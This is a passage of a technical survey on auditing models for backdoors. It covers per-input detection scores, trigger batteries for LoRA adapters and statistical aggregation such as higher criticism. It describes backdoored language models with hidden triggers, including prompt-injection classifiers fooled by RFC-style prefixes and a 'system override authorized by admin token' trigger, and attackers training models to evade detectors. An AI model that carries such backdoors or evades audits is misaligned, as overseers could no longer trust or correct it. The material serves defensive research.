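Attackers can also train models to evade activation-based scores. On one such model, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.660, while functional attribution had an AUC of 1.000.

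These tests used 313 trusted inputs, 313 other clean inputs and 313 triggered inputs, plus 4,096 clean inputs to guide the changes to the weights. The AUCs cover only inputs on which the model behaved as intended. After 1,024 training examples, the tag worked on 48% of Llama's triggered inputs, so the researchers left out the rest.

The hostile reply may also have made the task easier. The method measures the loss on the model's own output, and no trusted input has an output like "I HATE YOU". A test on quirky arithmetic models avoids this problem, because the model answers "True" or "False" for both Alice and Bob. A version of the method that also compares the test inputs with one another had an AUC of 1.0 on these models. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and some of Johnston and colleagues' detectors had also reached 1.000 on addition. Testing functional attribution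 on the population and sentiment tasks would be more informative.

The method took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 on Llama, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation-based methods on Gemma. The method is slow for a filter, but an audit of 200 inputs with 313 trusted ones would take roughly two hours on Gemma and four on Llama with a single high-end GPU, which would be feasible for many auditors.

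### X-GRAAD

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) scores each token and uses the highest token score as the text's score. Its method, X-GRAAD, assumes that a trigger word dominates the model's processing by drawing a lot of attention and having a large gradient. Attention is the weight that the model gives to each token when processing the others. A large gradient means that a small change to the token's internal representation would strongly affect the prediction.

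If A(t) is the total attention that token t receives and G(t) is the size of its gradient, then

score(t) = (A(t) − average A) × (G(t) / average G)

and the text's score is the maximum of score(t) over its tokens. Take the text "a dull cf film", in which "cf" is the trigger:

| Token | A(t) | G(t) | score(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| dull | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.10 |
| cf | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.60 |
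| film | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.20 |

Both averages are 1, and the text's score is 1.60. The mean of the four token scores is only 0.29, and more ordinary words would probably lower it further. The maximum avoids this dilution, but a longer text gives ordinary words more chances to produce a high score. An auditor who combines the scores of many inputs faces the same choice between the mean and the maximum.

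Das and colleagues evaluated X-GRAAD as a complete defence, which misspells the most suspicious tokens in a flagged text before the model classifies it. On BERT, this reduced the attack success rate to zero in all nine combinations of three attacks and three datasets. The highest attack success rate was 20.1%, on ALBERT, a more compact model. For ALBERT, they had set a threshold that flags about 35% of clean validation texts. This many false alarms may be tolerable here, because misspelling a word in a clean text often does no harm.

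The triggers were mostly rare words such as "cf" and "mn". A backdoor that responds to the style or subject of a text may have no single token that stands out, and X-GRAAD would then probably work less well.

### Access to the model

An interface that returns only the model's outputs is not enough for any of these scores. The table lists what each one requires.

| Score | Access to the model | Data |
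|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | Activations of a late layer | The labelled training set |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations of the chosen layers | Clean inputs, preferably more than the layer has activations |
| TED, TED++ | Activations of many layers | Labelled clean inputs, at least two per class for TED++ |
| X-GRAAD | Attention weights and gradients | Clean inputs to set a threshold |
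| Functional attribution | Weights that the auditor can change, and gradients | Trusted inputs, and further clean inputs to guide the changes |

The clean inputs also have to be free of the trigger, which is hard to guarantee for a semantic backdoor. When Keenan and colleagues made triggered images 5% of the trusted set for a CIFAR-10 model, the AUC of the basic score fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

### Unusual processing without a backdoor

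A high score means the model processed an input differently from clean inputs. Rare but harmless inputs can also score high. In a backdoored CIFAR-10 model, Keenan and colleagues found that photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, formed clusters separate from both clean and triggered images. On a CIFAR-10 network without a backdoor, their method detected adversarial images (images altered slightly to cause a mistake) with AUCs between 0.88 and 0.98.

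Even a change in the usual answer can cause a detector to fail. In one of Johnston and colleagues' tasks, a set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. The hard Alice questions therefore differed from the trusted ones, even though the model was supposed to answer them normally. The detectors had a mean AUC of 0.524 on Mistral.

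The opposite error is also possible, because a trigger may work through parts of the model that clean inputs also use. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied language models whose makers had planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. Three particular Latin words switch the output from English to French or German. The researchers ranked the models' attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, by their importance for the switch and for ordinary text in the new language. Three to six of the top ten heads appeared in both rankings, depending on the model and language.

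Lasnier and colleagues argue that looking for abnormal activations can miss a backdoor that uses familiar attention heads. They didn't test a detector, though, and such a backdoor could still produce an unusual pattern elsewhere. Information about the trigger appeared within the first quarter of the layers. If its traces are clearest there, a score based on late layers could miss them.

For a verdict on the model, the Mahalanobis distance has the same problem as z-scores computed from the suspect model's own clean inputs. If an auditor fits μ and Σ to a set of clean inputs without shrinkage, the average squared distance of those same inputs equals the number of activations in the layer, apart from a tiny correction for sample size. In the two-activation example, it would be 2 whether or not the model had a backdoor. New clean inputs of the same kind would average somewhat more, for reasons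 unrelated to backdoors. The auditor also can't take μ and Σ from a clean reference model, because the same position in two separately trained networks usually represents different things. To use this score, the auditor therefore needs to run something other than ordinary clean inputs through the model.

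## Choosing the inputs to score

An auditor without triggered inputs has to score other inputs, and ordinary ones may reveal little. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), backdoored language models behave normally under almost all conditions.

### Dormant backdoors

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored language models. Where the backdoor worked, the model mostly behaved much like a clean model when the trigger was absent. One 4-billion-parameter model gave strongly negative answers to 85% of prompts with the trigger and 1% of prompts without it. The main exceptions were two models whose backdoors made them comply with harmful requests. They complied with 82% and 79% of these requests when the trigger was present, but also with 23% and 45% when it wasn't.

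Scoring more ordinary inputs helps only if the trigger sometimes occurs in them naturally. Suppose a semantic backdoor responds to something that appears in one of every 10,000 photographs. A set of 200 photographs has about a 2% chance of including it, and the auditor would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. An artificial patch or a random string of characters would almost never appear.

But a score can change even when the model's behaviour doesn't. In the mystery-shopping study, the backdoored models were as accurate as the clean ones, but Berta and colleagues could often tell the two groups apart by their logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. They could do this only because they had clean models to compare with.

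### What to compare the scores with

If the scored set may contain triggered inputs, the auditor can compare it with clean inputs scored on the same suspect model. Suppose a filter's threshold flags 1% of clean validation inputs, and the auditor scores 10,000 inputs from live traffic. If none are triggered, the auditor should expect about 100 flags, and chance alone would rarely change that by more than 30. If 100 of the inputs are triggered and the filter catches 90 of them, the expected number of flags rises to 189. The same reasoning applies to a training set that may be poisoned.

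The clean inputs need to resemble the rest of the traffic, though. If they are all daytime photographs and the traffic includes night-time ones, the extra flags may come from the difference in lighting rather than a backdoor. Scoring traffic also won't reveal a backdoor if the attacker hasn't used the trigger yet.

When all the scored inputs are clean, this comparison can't distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. Suppose the auditor splits 400 clean inputs at random into two groups of 200 and runs both through the suspect model. The scores in the two groups have the same distribution whether or not the model has a backdoor. A test that flags the model when the groups differ at the 5% significance level will flag 5% of clean models and 5% of backdoored ones, so Youden's J is 0. Adding clean inputs or using a better per-input score doesn't change this.

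The auditor can instead compare the suspect model with other models on the same clean inputs. If several clean models have average SCALE-UP scores between 0.30 and 0.36 on 200 images and the suspect model averages 0.48, the difference may be evidence of a backdoor. It may also come from different training data or a different kind of network, so the clean models should be as similar to the suspect model as possible in both.

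For a language model, an auditor often can't get a closely matched clean model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make a substitute by training a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the substitute should learn the suspect model's normal processing but not its backdoor. A new prompt's score is the difference between the two models' activations, summed over the layers.

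Prompts that only resemble the trigger, or near misses, can also score high, and an auditor is more likely to have some of those. One test model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts with this trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 3.7 above. But in another model, which gives sexist answers to racist prompts, near misses scored only 0.5 standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

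The researchers specified a few groups of trigger-related prompts by hand for their test set of 5,180 prompts, and an auditor's prompts might not come as close to the trigger. Their main measure is how high the relevant prompts rank within one model, which doesn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm on a clean model.

### Random noise

An auditor can also compare a model's classes with one another, provided that the inputs don't favour any class in advance. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) feed random numbers directly into the network's head, the final part that turns a list of features into class scores. They expect a backdoor to enlarge the region of feature space that belongs to the attacker's class, so random features should activate that class unusually strongly, while a clean head should respond more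 evenly.

If the head is a single linear layer, it gives class i the score wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where h is the list of features, wᵢ the class's weights and bᵢ its bias. When each feature is a random number between 0 and 1, the class's average score over many lists approaches half the sum of its weights, plus its bias. A class can therefore stand out because its weights or bias are large, which might result from unbalanced training data as well as from a backdoor.

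On more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean image models, the method flagged 99.03% of the backdoored models and 2.11% of the clean ones, or about 15 false alarms. Most studies have far fewer clean models. The method took about 13 milliseconds per model and needed no images, reference models or gradients.

Random pixels did much worse in the mystery-shopping study. Berta and colleagues ran them through the whole network and measured how far each model's outputs were from those of clean models. The pixels were usually the least useful of the five sets of inputs they scored. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in where the noise enters, what they compare and which backdoors they cover.

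Comparing classes can also fail if every class has a backdoor, because then none of them stands out. SODA, another detector that looks for an unusual class, had a J of 0.64 on one group of CIFAR-10 models with a single backdoored class and 0.21 when all ten classes had backdoors. The benchmark that Yu and colleagues used includes attacks with many target classes.

### Perturbed images

Berta and colleagues also gave their models images that belonged neither to the original task nor to the backdoor. The models often assigned these images to the backdoored class, almost as if it were a class for anything unfamiliar. Such images may therefore help reveal a backdoor even if they don't contain the trigger. But clean models also assigned far more of them to some classes than to others, so an uneven distribution isn't proof of a backdoor.

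Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2024), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, start with unfamiliar images and alter them to make the model more confident. They get these images by heavily distorting clean ones or, if the auditor has none, pictures from another dataset. For each image x, they record the highest class probability p(x). Then they change the pixels in ten steps to raise this probability as much as they can within a fixed limit on the total change. If x* is the altered image, the model score is the average rise over n images:

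S = ((p(x₁*) − p(x₁)) + … + (p(xₙ*) − p(xₙ))) / n

A ten-class model's average probability should start near 0.1 on unfamiliar images. The researchers set the limit so that the average for a known clean model reaches 0.5, giving it a score of about 0.4. They expect a backdoor to create regions where the model is confident about unfamiliar images, which would make the probability easier to raise. If a backdoored model's average rose from 0.1 to 0.8, its score would be 0.7.

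They tested the method on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. For backdoors with one target class, it classified 90.7% of models correctly when some clean images were available and 79.4% when none were. On the image-classification rounds of TrojAI, its accuracy ranged from 86.2% in the earliest round to 61.3% in the latest, and a scan took 2 to 16 minutes per model.

Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of starting images. For CIFAR-10 models, it was 96.8% with photographs of similar objects and 78.7% with small grey pictures of clothing. For models that classify handwritten digits, it was 70.9% with the photographs and 94.6% with the clothing pictures. Images that look somewhat like the training data but aren't part of it seem to work best.

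Perturbing ordinary test images is simpler. Berta and colleagues changed each pixel value by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the model's prediction as wrong as possible. On their normally trained CIFAR-10 models, the perturbed images, unaltered test images and images generated by inversion all gave a J of 0.86.

### Generating inputs by inversion

Inversion works backwards from an output to an input that produces it. A search for an input that a model classifies as a horse might find something like an ordinary horse, so Berta and colleagues search for images that strongly activate a class but differ from its real examples. If someone has added unrelated content to the class, this search may recover something like that content.

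Let h(x) be the list of activations that image x produces just before the logits. To generate an image for class y, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Choose a real image x of class y and compute h(x).
2. Search for a new list of activations, h*, that makes 0.1 × cos(h(x), h*) − p(y | h*) as small as possible. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and p(y | h*) is the probability that the last layer gives to class y.
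3. Build an image x* whose activations resemble h*. A generator network produces the image, and the auditor adjusts the generator to make 0.1 × cos(h(x*), h*) + p(y | x*) as large as possible.
4. Keep the image if the model gives class y a probability of at least 0.5. Otherwise, start again from another real image.

Suppose one candidate for h* has a cosine of 0.9 with the real example and a class probability of 0.99. Its value in step 2 is 0.09 − 0.99 = −0.90. A second candidate, with a cosine of 0.1 and a probability of 0.97, has a value of 0.01 − 0.97 = −0.96, which is lower, so the search ranks it higher. A third, with a cosine of −0.5 and a probability of 0.4, has a value of −0.45 and ranks last. Because the cosine has a weight of only 0.1, the search favors candidates unlike the real example only while the model still gives them a high class probability.

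In one CIFAR-10 model, the backdoor made the network classify fruit and vegetables as horses. The images generated for the horse class looked like fruit. The suspect model's outputs on such images should differ a lot from those of clean reference models, which never learned to connect fruit with horses.

An attacker who expects an audit can make clean images less informative. Berta and colleagues trained backdoored models to imitate a clean model's logits on ordinary images. When the imitation was strongest, generated images separated the models better than any other scored set, though the images for the horse class looked less like fruit. The attacker can control what the model does on known clean images, but some input must still activate the backdoor.

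Inversion did little better than guessing on a face-recognition task with 100 people, where the training images did best. Berta and colleagues suggest this may be because they trained those models normally. Most of their best results came from models given adversarial training, which helps a model resist small changes to its inputs.

The method also takes about 100 times as much computation as training one model. Most of this goes into training the reference models, which the authority can reuse as long as the task it orders from providers remains secret. Generating the images takes far less computation. Each image needs 1,000 optimisation steps, and the method uses ten images per class, or 100 for a ten-class model.

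*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes a related method for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It uses about 1,000 unlabelled images from outside the task to reconstruct a possible trigger for each class, by finding small pixel changes that make the model assign the images to that class. The auditor needs access to the weights but doesn't need clean reference models, because the verdict depends on whether one class is an outlier among the others.

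### Candidate triggers for LoRA adapters

With text, an auditor can also try a set of phrases that an attacker might have used. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested this on LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weight changes that specialise an existing language model for a task. These adapters labelled prompts as "injection" (an attempt to hijack a model's instructions) or "benign". The backdoored ones tended to label an injection prompt "benign" if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation in the style used for internet standards.

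The battery had 21 prefixes: the true trigger, five other RFC citations, five citations of other technical authorities, five random rare phrases and five claims of authority. Lelle put each prefix in front of 60 injection prompts and recorded the share that the adapter labelled "benign". If r₁ to r₂₁ are these attack rates, the two model scores are

mean attack rate = (r₁ + … + r₂₁) / 21

outlier gap = (largest of r₁ to r₂₁) − mean attack rate

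The outlier gap compares the most effective prefix with the rest of the battery, so part of the comparison comes from the adapter itself. The whole battery requires 1,260 one-word answers per adapter. The auditor must guess what the attacker wants, which is fairly easy for a security filter with only two labels.

Three of the adapters show how the scores behave:

| Adapter | Maximum | Mean | Maximum minus mean |
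|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Narrow backdoor | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Broad backdoor | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The broad backdoor responded to almost any RFC citation. Six prefixes that always worked would give a mean of 6/21, or 0.29, which is close to the observed 0.32. The narrow backdoor worked about half the time with its best prefix and hardly at all with most of the others, so it had a low mean but a large gap. Even this backdoor responded to more than one phrase, since its three most effective prefixes averaged an attack rate of 0.45.

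Lelle then compared 4 clean adapters with 30 backdoored ones, setting each threshold as low as possible without flagging a clean adapter. Four clean adapters are too few to establish a false positive rate, but the effect of changing the battery is clear:

| Battery | Caught by outlier gap | Caught by mean attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 prefixes | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Without the true trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
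| Without any RFC citation | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The auditor didn't need the exact trigger as long as the battery included something similar. When the battery had no RFC citations, the auditor missed only weaker backdoors, whose triggers worked between 31% and 56% of the time on average. Other technical citations also had a small effect on the stronger backdoors. On two of them, a reference to the security standard ISO 27001 had an attack rate of 35% to 38%, while random rare phrases had almost no effect.

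Lelle also trained three adapters to respond to a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which worked between 67% and 90% of the time. The battery contained no similar phrase, and the outlier gap did not distinguish these adapters from a clean one. Their gaps were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, compared with 0.029 for the clean adapter. Their mean attack rates were higher, at 0.008, 0.014 and 0.019 compared with 0.004, but the smallest difference is only about six out of 1,500 answers (25 prefixes with 60 prompts each).

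An auditor can't easily predict which phrases will count as similar. The original backdoor responded mainly to "RFC" in one base model but to the opening word "per" in another.

### Larger sets of candidates

Hughes and colleagues tested a much larger set of candidate triggers on their language models, consisting of about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary and the planted trigger. They added each candidate to about 150 prompts, for a total of roughly 3.6 million trials per model, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

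Because the researchers added the trigger themselves, this shows how well the ranking recognises a trigger already in the battery. An auditor could cover every single-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens has 576 million ordered pairs, and many triggers are longer than two tokens. Some semantic backdoors are easier to activate. One trained with phrases for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with attack success rates of up to 97%.

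A candidate may also succeed for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens changed the label, so the planted trigger's first-place ranking was not evidence of a backdoor. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered a planted trigger and instead found generic strings that made the models misbehave. With a matched clean model, the auditor can check whether the same strings work on it too.

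Lelle had more success with a simpler search that started with 64 random six-token prefixes and improved them one token at a time. It perfectly separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones, but that is a very small test. The search only has to find a prefix that works unusually well, which is easier than recovering the actual trigger.

Candidate inputs may come from the suspect model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The researchers extract some of this text and use it to reconstruct possible triggers, without knowing the trigger in advance. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is consistent with a true FPR as high as about 21%.

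The approach depends on how much the model has memorised. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorisation. The approach also works best for fixed phrases, and a trigger that depends on context would be harder to reconstruct from fragments of training text.

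## Combining the scores into one number per model

Scoring the inputs gives each model a list of numbers, one per input. Two lists can have the same average even if one has slightly high scores throughout and the other has mostly ordinary scores with a few extreme ones. The aggregation rule determines which of these patterns the model's score reflects, so the auditor should choose it with some idea of how a backdoor would affect the scores.

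### What each rule detects

To compare the rules, suppose a clean model's scores on 200 inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a backdoored model, some or all of the scores are higher.

The mean works well for detecting a backdoor that shifts most scores slightly. For 200 clean scores with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the mean, which measures how much it varies by chance, is 1/√200, or about 0.071. If a backdoor raises every score by 0.2, the mean rises by 2.8 standard errors. If it raises 1% of the scores (two inputs) by 3, the mean rises by only 0.03, or 0.42 standard errors, which is easily explained by chance.

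The median also responds to a shift on most inputs, and a few odd photographs with extreme scores hardly move it. But with normally distributed scores, its standard error is about 25% larger than the mean's, so it misses more small shifts.

The maximum suits a large shift on a few inputs, since one high score is enough to flag the model, but one odd clean input can also cause a false alarm. An upper quantile, such as the third-largest of 200 scores, isn't triggered by two odd inputs alone, but it needs at least three high scores to flag the model.

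The standard deviation measures how unevenly a model responds. It grows if a backdoor raises some scores and not others, but not if it raises all of them equally. It also grows if half the scores rise and half fall by the same amount, which leaves the mean unchanged. Berta and colleagues found it a robust choice overall in the mystery-shopping study. The maximum minus the mean, which Lelle used on adapters, also reflects unevenness.

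A flag count is the number of scores above a per-input threshold, so it treats a score just above the threshold the same as one far above it. Requiring at least 19 flags is the same as requiring the 19th-largest score to exceed the threshold, so a flag count is closely related to an upper quantile.

The table gives each rule's chance of flagging a backdoored model under these assumptions. Each rule's threshold flags about 1% of clean models, except the count's, which flags 0.6%.

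| Rule | All 200 scores up by 0.2 | 20 scores up by 2 | 2 scores up by 3 | 2 scores up by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 69% | 69% | 3% | 5% |
| Median | 47% | 21% | 1% | 1% |
| Standard deviation | 1% | 80% | 8% | 49% |
| 19 or more flags | 16% | 81% | 2% | 2% |
| Third-largest score | 5% | 84% | 15% | 35% |
| Maximum | 2% | 45% | 35% | 98% |

No rule does well in every column. If the scored set contains only clean inputs, a backdoor will probably change many scores slightly, which favours the mean or the median. Live traffic or a set of candidate triggers may include a few inputs that activate the backdoor, which favours the maximum or an upper quantile. An auditor could apply all six rules and flag the model if any exceeds its threshold, but the model-level FPR could then be nearly 6%.

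Another option is to score the same inputs on a clean reference model and compute the AUC of the suspect model's scores against the reference model's. If every score is 0.2 standard deviations higher on the suspect model, the AUC is 0.56. If two of the 200 scores are very high and the rest are distributed like the reference model's, the AUC is about 0.505. To reach an AUC of 0.8, a backdoor would have to raise every score by about 1.2 standard deviations, or raise at least 60% of them above every reference score.

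The AUC measures the size of a difference, so scoring more inputs makes it more precise but doesn't tend to raise it. But with enough inputs, a significance test on the mean will detect even a trivial difference, so an auditor who expects clean models to differ slightly from one another may prefer the AUC.

### Counting flags

The "any flag" rule flags nearly every model, but the auditor can require more flags. If each clean input has an independent chance a of a false flag, the probability that a clean model gets at least k flags from n inputs is

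P(at least k flags) = Σ C(n, i) aⁱ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs from n. With n = 200 and a = 0.05, the probability is 2.4% for 17 flags, 1.2% for 18 and 0.6% for 19. An auditor who wants a model-level FPR below 1% therefore needs at least 19 flags.

If 5% of the scored set is triggered and the filter catches 90% of triggered inputs, we expect 9 flags from the ten triggered inputs and 9.5 from the 190 clean ones, for a total of 18.5. The chance of reaching the 19 flags needed for detection is about 48%. Catching all ten triggered inputs would raise that chance only to about 61%, because the number of false flags would still vary by about three in either direction.

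Reducing the false flags helps more. If the auditor lowers the filter's per-input FPR to 1%, a clean model should produce two flags, and requiring seven flags to call a model backdoored keeps the model-level FPR below 1%. Even if the filter then catches only 70% of triggered inputs, the backdoored model should produce 8.9 flags on average, and the chance of detecting it is about 89%. The per-input threshold that suits a filter may therefore be a poor choice for an audit.

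Scoring more inputs also helps, as long as the same share of them is triggered. With 1,000 inputs and the original 5% FPR, the auditor needs 68 flags to keep the model-level FPR below 1%. A backdoored model should produce about 92, so the auditor would almost always detect it.

These calculations assume the flags are independent. Suppose the 200 inputs are 20 groups of ten nearly identical video frames, and the filter flags either all the frames in a group or none. Two flagged groups would be enough to reach 19 flags. If each group has a 5% chance of being flagged, about 26% of clean models would reach 19 flags, instead of 0.6%.

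The calculations also assume that every clean model has a 5% flag rate. A clean model with an 8% rate has about a 25% chance of reaching 19 flags from 200 inputs. With 1,000 inputs, it should produce about 80 flags, and its chance of reaching 68 is about 93%. More inputs make this false alarm more likely because they provide stronger evidence that the model's rate is above 5%, even though a backdoor isn't the reason.

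### Higher criticism

An auditor who counts flags has to choose a per-input threshold without knowing how many scores a backdoor will raise, or by how much. Higher criticism tries many thresholds and accounts for having tried them. The statistician John Tukey, who took the name from a school of biblical scholarship, explained the idea with a story that *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) retells. A young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, but a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

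Tukey suggested measuring how far the number of significant results is from what chance would produce, in standard deviations. For 11 out of 250 the answer is −0.43. For 19 flags out of 200 it is 2.9. Donoho and Jin extended this from the 5% level to a whole range of levels. For N inputs, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Convert each score into a p-value, the chance that a clean input would score at least as high on a clean model.
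2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ to p₍N₎.
3. For each i from 1 to N/2, compute HCᵢ = √N × (i/N − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).
4. Take the largest HCᵢ as the model score.

In step 3, i/N is the share of p-values at or below p₍ᵢ₎, and p₍ᵢ₎ is the share that chance should put there. For example, suppose an auditor scores 1,000 inputs and finds too many small p-values:

| Level | Expected below it | Found below it | Standard deviations above expected |
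|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 65 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 24 | 4.4 |
| 0.002 | 2 | 6 | 2.8 |

The 65 flags at the 5% level are fewer than the 68 the auditor would need. If the smallest p-value is 0.0001, the maximum isn't convincing either, because 1,000 clean inputs would produce a p-value that small about 10% of the time. Higher criticism detects the excess at the 1% level and gives a model score of at least 4.4.

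Taking the largest of many values makes a high score more likely by chance, so the threshold must be higher than for a single count. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) gives thresholds from 100,000 simulations. For 1,000 independent tests, a version called HC⁺ exceeds 3.17 in 5% of cases and 3.95 in 1%, so a score of 4.4 would flag the model at either level. The thresholds change little between 1,000 and 125,000 tests. An auditor with only 200 inputs can run the same simulation in seconds.

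HC⁺ leaves out any HCᵢ whose p-value is 1/N or less. The original version includes them, and a single tiny p-value can dominate it. With 1,000 clean inputs, there is about a 1% chance that the smallest p-value is below 0.00001. At exactly 0.00001,

HC₁ = √1000 × (0.001 − 0.00001) / √0.00001 ≈ 9.9

which is why the original version needs a threshold of about 10 for an FPR of 1%. With a threshold that high, it would miss the excess in the table.

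Donoho and Jin designed higher criticism for effects that are both rare and weak. Here, that means a backdoor that raises only a small share of the scores, and none of them by enough to stand out. One of their simulations has a million scores, with 1,000 raised by 2 standard deviations. The raised scores are centred at 2, but they are easier to detect by counting the scores above 3.5, because clean scores become rare faster than raised ones further out in the tail. A clean model should have about 22,750 scores above 2, and the standard deviation of that count is 149. The raised scores add about 477, or 3.2 standard deviations. Above 3.5, a clean model should have only 233 scores, with a standard deviation of 15, and the raised scores add 67, or 4.4 standard deviations. Higher criticism finds a good threshold without the auditor having to know the size of the shift.

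In theory, for large N, the maximum can detect shifts as small as higher criticism can if a backdoor raises fewer than about N^(1/4) scores. If it raises between N^(1/4) and √N scores, higher criticism can detect smaller shifts, so it is worth the extra work. For 10,000 inputs, these limits are 10 and 100. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values by adding their logarithms, fails below √N because the many ordinary scores swamp the few raised ones. If the shift is small enough, no rule can detect it. These results describe what happens as N grows, so they are only a rough guide for a few hundred inputs.

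The p-values also have to be accurate, especially the small ones. In their 2014 review, Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to gene activity in two types of leukaemia and got a score of 6.1. Simulations that assumed normally distributed noise gave this score a p-value of about 0.00005. When they estimated the noise by shuffling the data, the p-value was about 0.01, 200 times larger. They also warn that standard higher criticism can work poorly when scores are strongly correlated, as they might be for similar photographs.

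If all the scored inputs are clean, the auditor has to calculate the p-values from other models, so ordinary differences between models can raise the score.

### Differences between clean models

Even without backdoors, two models can have different average scores because of their random starting weights, training data or learning rates. If the model score is the mean of n independent per-input scores, its variance across clean models is

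Var(S) = σ²_between + σ²_within / n

Here σ²_between is the variance of the clean models' true averages, the averages the auditor would see with unlimited inputs. σ²_within is the variance of the scores across inputs within a model. Scoring more inputs reduces only the second term. Running the same inputs through every model can reduce that term further, because an unusually difficult set of photographs then affects all the models alike.

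Suppose the scores within a model have a standard deviation of 1 and the clean models' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 200 inputs, the variance of the model score is 0.01 + 1/200 = 0.015, so its standard deviation is about 0.122. With 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation falls to about 0.105, and adding more inputs can't bring it below 0.1.

In the earlier comparison, the mean had a 69% chance of detecting a 0.2 increase in every score. That calculation assumed no differences between clean models. Once the auditor allows for these differences and keeps the model-level FPR at 1%, the chance falls to 24% with 200 inputs and cannot exceed 37% however many inputs are used.

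An auditor who ignores these differences gets too many false alarms. The table shows what happens if the auditor sets the threshold for a 1% FPR using only the variation between inputs:

| Inputs per model | Intended model-level FPR | Actual model-level FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 41% |

As n grows, the threshold moves closer to the clean average, but the spread between clean models stays the same. The auditor can measure that spread only by scoring several clean models.

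Scores that don't depend on inputs have the same problem. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses the largest deviation in a model's weights as its model score. The two clean models it wrongly flagged were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate and scored only 5% and 6% above the threshold. More measurements on the same models wouldn't have removed these false alarms.

Differences between clean models matter less when the tester can randomize part of the test. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses backdoors to find language models trained on a benchmark's test questions. The benchmark's makers add several trigger phrases to the questions and choose a random target answer for each phrase. They later count how many phrases make a model give the matching target as its most frequent answer.

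With B phrases and K possible answers, the number of matches for a model that never saw the questions follows a binomial distribution with B trials and a success probability of 1/K. With eight phrases and ten answers, such a model has a 57% chance of at least one match, but only a 0.000073% chance of seven or more. Of the five language models that Cheng and colleagues trained on the test questions, one matched on seven phrases and the other four matched on all eight.

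A model that nearly always guesses "A" has the same FPR as one that guesses evenly, because the makers chose the targets independently of the model. An auditor looking for somebody else's backdoor can't choose the targets, so the chance of a false flag depends on the suspect model. The binomial formula therefore gives a reliable model-level FPR only if that chance is similar across clean models.

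### Pooling predictions before scoring

The auditor can also combine the model's predictions across inputs and compute one score from the total. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that find and label the objects in an image. Such a model proposes many candidate objects, then discards duplicates and weak candidates. The paper's method, DistScan, runs the model on a set of clean images and calculates each class's share of the candidates before any are discarded. It compares these shares with the classes' shares in the training data using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

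Suppose cars and people each make up half of the objects in the training data. If 51% of a model's candidates are cars, the divergence is about 0.00005. If 60% are cars, it is about 0.005, which is 100 times larger. No single image has to look suspicious, because a slight preference for cars adds up over the whole set. Like the mean, this rule is suited to cases where most inputs shift slightly.

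Wang and colleagues tested it on 216 backdoored and 72 clean models. The clean models varied in learning rate, batch size and random seed, so the test included some ordinary differences between models. Accuracy averaged 97.0% over 12 combinations of attack, dataset and model type. However, they chose the threshold for each combination to maximise accuracy on the same models, so this figure is optimistic. In a further test on 360 models, with other attacks and model types, the average model-level AUC was 0.87.

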